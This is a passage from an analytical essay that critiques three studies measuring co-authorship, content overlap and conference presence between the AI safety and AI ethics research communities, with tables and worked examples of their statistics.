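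The homophily figure needs a baseline, because even random pairing would produce many links within each field. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within their field. These figures imply that random pairing would keep about 51 percent of all links within a field. The gap is still large, since links between the fields are about a third as common as chance would make them (17 percent of all links instead of 49).

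Part of that gap comes from how authors are labelled. Authors labelled pure safety or pure ethics have written only papers of that kind, so the two groups can't have written any together. Every collaboration between the two sides must therefore include an author with a mixed record. These authors make up 51 percent of the network, and the published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation assigned each of them to one side or the other. Describing the 83 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is therefore misleading.

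A joint paper also helps to determine the label of everyone who wrote it. If two researchers have two papers each and share one of them, half of each person's record is the same paper, so they will tend to get the same label even if their other work is quite different. Assigning labels at random removes both this effect and any real separation between the communities, so a comparison with random labels can't be used to distinguish the two. A fairer test would label each pair of authors without counting the papers they share.

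The concentration result is even less informative about safety and ethics. The top 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the chains with the real labels and 86.4 percent with random ones. In most co-author networks, a few prolific people connect everyone else. Contact between the two fields does run through a small number of researchers, but so would contact between any two groups of authors chosen at random from this network.

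The study pools six years of papers, so its main results can't show whether the two communities were growing closer or further apart. It also starts in 2020, after the first two AIES meetings.

### Papers that discuss the other field

Co-authorship does not show whether a paper discusses what divides the two fields, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of papers. Their ethics collection is the 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT since both began in 2018. Safety has no comparable conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints.

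A language model read each paper and gave it two marks from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper takes up the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 95.4% |
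| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

A confrontational paper might argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that real systems often lack. A safety paper that shows coexistence might discuss bias alongside safety risks without considering whether the remedies for one conflict with the remedies for the other. A bridging paper might take a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, and consider whose preferences the model should learn.

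Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mention the other field. "Disengagement" is a loaded name for this group, which is the largest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the marks can't show whether an author left out the other field on purpose. For example, a study of whether hospital booking software treats patients equally has no particular reason to mention extinction.

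Confrontational and bridging papers are both rare. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from the ethics side, while 38 of the 59 bridging papers come from the safety side. Among papers that mention the other field, however, bridging is about equally common, at 4.8 percent in ethics and 5.4 percent in safety.

These numbers are small and come from an imperfect classifier. The researchers checked all 172 papers it first placed in the three rare modes, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 it called disengaged. Each error in that sample would represent about 34 papers in the whole collection, so two errors would imply more missed papers than the study has bridging ones. Agreement between the researchers and the model was also modest until the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own labels. Still, even if there were three times as many bridging papers, they would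 make up only 5 percent of the collection.

The fields do meet on some subjects that the early governance papers covered. In each of the three rare modes, about one paper in seven discusses how racing to develop AI makes safety a collective problem, a subject Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh brought to AIES in 2018. Most of these papers agree that competition undermines precautions, and they differ mainly over whether anyone can make cooperation between developers or states credible. The fields also both discuss openness about research and models. Some papers approach it through misuse and staged release, as Shevlane and Dafoe did, and others discuss who controls AI and who can afford it.

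That doesn't show that the early papers led researchers to these subjects. By 2025 governments were often talking about an AI race and companies were arguing over open weights, so researchers in both fields would probably have taken them up anyway.

### Safety research at the ethics conferences

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their main focus. They defined safety narrowly as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent) and overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213 that year.

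Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which are AIES, FAccT and a smaller meeting called EAAMO. Silva and Oduro conclude that safety research barely enters these places. But the three are tiny next to the machine-learning conferences, so it is fairer to ask what share of each programme is about safety. Silva and Oduro's totals give the following:

| | Ethics conferences | Machine-learning and language conferences |
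|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 36 of 1,249 (2.9%) | 864 of 47,881 (1.8%) |
| 2025 | 27 of 459 (5.9%) | 1,255 of 19,701 (6.4%) |

In 2025, a paper at an ethics conference was about as likely to be on safety as a paper at a technical one, and safety's share of the ethics programmes was twice what it had been over the previous five years. AIES published just over half of the three conferences' papers that year. The increase in safety's share is the best sign in the three studies that the communities have moved closer, although 27 papers is a small number and researchers who present at the same conference don't necessarily listen to each other.

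The papers differ much more in content. Silva and Oduro find that 78 percent of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 percent of safety abstracts, and the safety figure hardly changed as the field grew. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro take this as evidence that safety researchers' picture of humanity leaves out Black people.

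Many of these papers may not name a community because of their topic. About 35 percent of them are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 37 percent of safety abstracts don't describe any harm. The study's definitions also classify most work on social bias as ethics. These factors don't explain as easily why race isn't a main topic in any of the 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased outputs.

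Silva and Oduro also found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, work badly for people who write in African American English. Those papers' researchers all presented the work as ethics. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 8 percent of harmless messages in African American English and 2 percent of other harmless messages, and one harmless message in 20 is in that dialect. The overall error rate is 2.3 percent. A safety team that looks only at the total would miss the problem, and an ethics researcher who never spoke to the team couldn't get the filter changed.

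Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields jointly study how their safeguards interfere with each other. This looks like a promising place to start because neither side has to accept the other's view of the far future. Roytburg and Miller similarly suggest a shared test in which a model must treat groups fairly while resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards.

### Where a governance paper ends up

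None of these studies has a category for governance, which was the main subject of the institutes' early papers. Roytburg and Miller took their regulatory terms from the ethics literature, so a paper on liability law could count as ethics even if its author wrote it out of concern about extinction. Silva and Oduro's method gives each paper a single focus. It puts 183 papers on governance and law under ethics and 28 on governance and policy under safety, and only six of those 28 are about strategy and forecasting. About 200 of the 1,708 papers at the ethics conferences fall into neither field.

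In "The Windfall Clause", O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about jobs and inequality, which are associated with ethics, and transformative AI, which is associated with safety. They didn't discuss either field's positions, so the paper would probably count as disengaged under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's criteria. Yet people in both fields could support the proposal. A study that looks for mentions of the divide would miss that kind of agreement, though it would easily find Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, which is about the divide itself.

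The three studies would also normally miss work published as institute reports, such as the full report on the Windfall Clause, the long version of the American survey and Dafoe's research agenda. Roytburg and Miller leave out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same work twice, and Silva and Oduro use only papers from the conferences' main programmes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include preprints, but only on the safety side. Their collection might therefore include a safety preprint that responds in detail to ethics researchers, but it would not include a think tank's ethics report that responds in detail to safety researchers. This could explain some of safety's lead in bridging.

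Some contact between the communities does not appear in any of these records. For example, Maas replied to Erdélyi and Goldsmith at the first AIES and later developed his reply into a paper with Cihon and Kemp. A co-author network doesn't show this exchange because the two groups never wrote together. Citations might show it, but Roytburg and Miller decided against using them because authors cite papers for many reasons, including to dismiss them.

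### Catastrophe at recent AIES meetings

AIES now publishes work on technical safety. The 2025 proceedings include a paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi on what counts as an explanation of a neural network's inner workings, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that research on bypassing language models' safeguards has started to appear at AIES and FAccT.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the words in titles and abstracts and found that those referring to catastrophic risk appeared almost entirely in the safety collection. Only safety papers discussed what the world might be like after artificial general intelligence. A paper can describe a disaster without mentioning it in the abstract, but a paper mainly about a catastrophe would probably mention it there.

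Even papers that address the divide between the safety and ethics communities focus more on how to discuss catastrophe than on how one would happen. Twenty-six of the 59 bridging papers and 14 of the 32 confrontational ones raise catastrophic risk while disputing how others present it. For example, they examine whether more computing power means more danger, or who benefits when experts call AI's advance inevitable.

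None of the three studies recorded whether a paper sets out the steps to a disaster. Silva and Oduro's subject counts suggest that such papers would be scarce at any of the ten conferences. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about the subjects closest to those steps, which are scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and controlling AI systems that might resist. The absence of such steps from the early AIES papers therefore now seems less specific to an ethics conference. Researchers who describe them may mostly do so in reports, preprints and forum posts.

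For 2025, someone could find out in about a week by reading the 27 safety papers from the ethics conferences and noting which ones explain how a disaster would unfold. They would also need to include the governance papers, since the early work from Oxford and Cambridge would mostly have been classed as governance.

### Who took up the early papers

The race paper has had a modest readership on SSRN, a website where scholars share papers, with 3,099 abstract views and 444 downloads since September 2019. These counts are a poor measure of its influence, because the conference proceedings are the obvious place to get the paper.

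Works that used the race paper include a review of AI ethics guidelines and the mathematical models by Han and colleagues, so it reached people with quite different interests. The best-known responses to the Windfall Clause come from people concerned with AI safety. Leike is a safety researcher, and Bova and colleagues studied whether the Clause could make transformative AI safer. These examples suggest that the race paper was used more widely across the two fields, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

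A paper's total citations don't show whether it connected the two fields. A paper with 300 citations, 290 of them from safety researchers, has done less to connect them than a paper with 60 split evenly between safety and ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled collection, so others can work out this split. They could also check whether the bridging papers on racing and openness cite the AIES papers of 2018 and 2020 more often than disengaged papers on the same subjects do. If the bridging papers rarely cite the AIES papers, the two fields most likely came to these subjects without the AIES papers' help.
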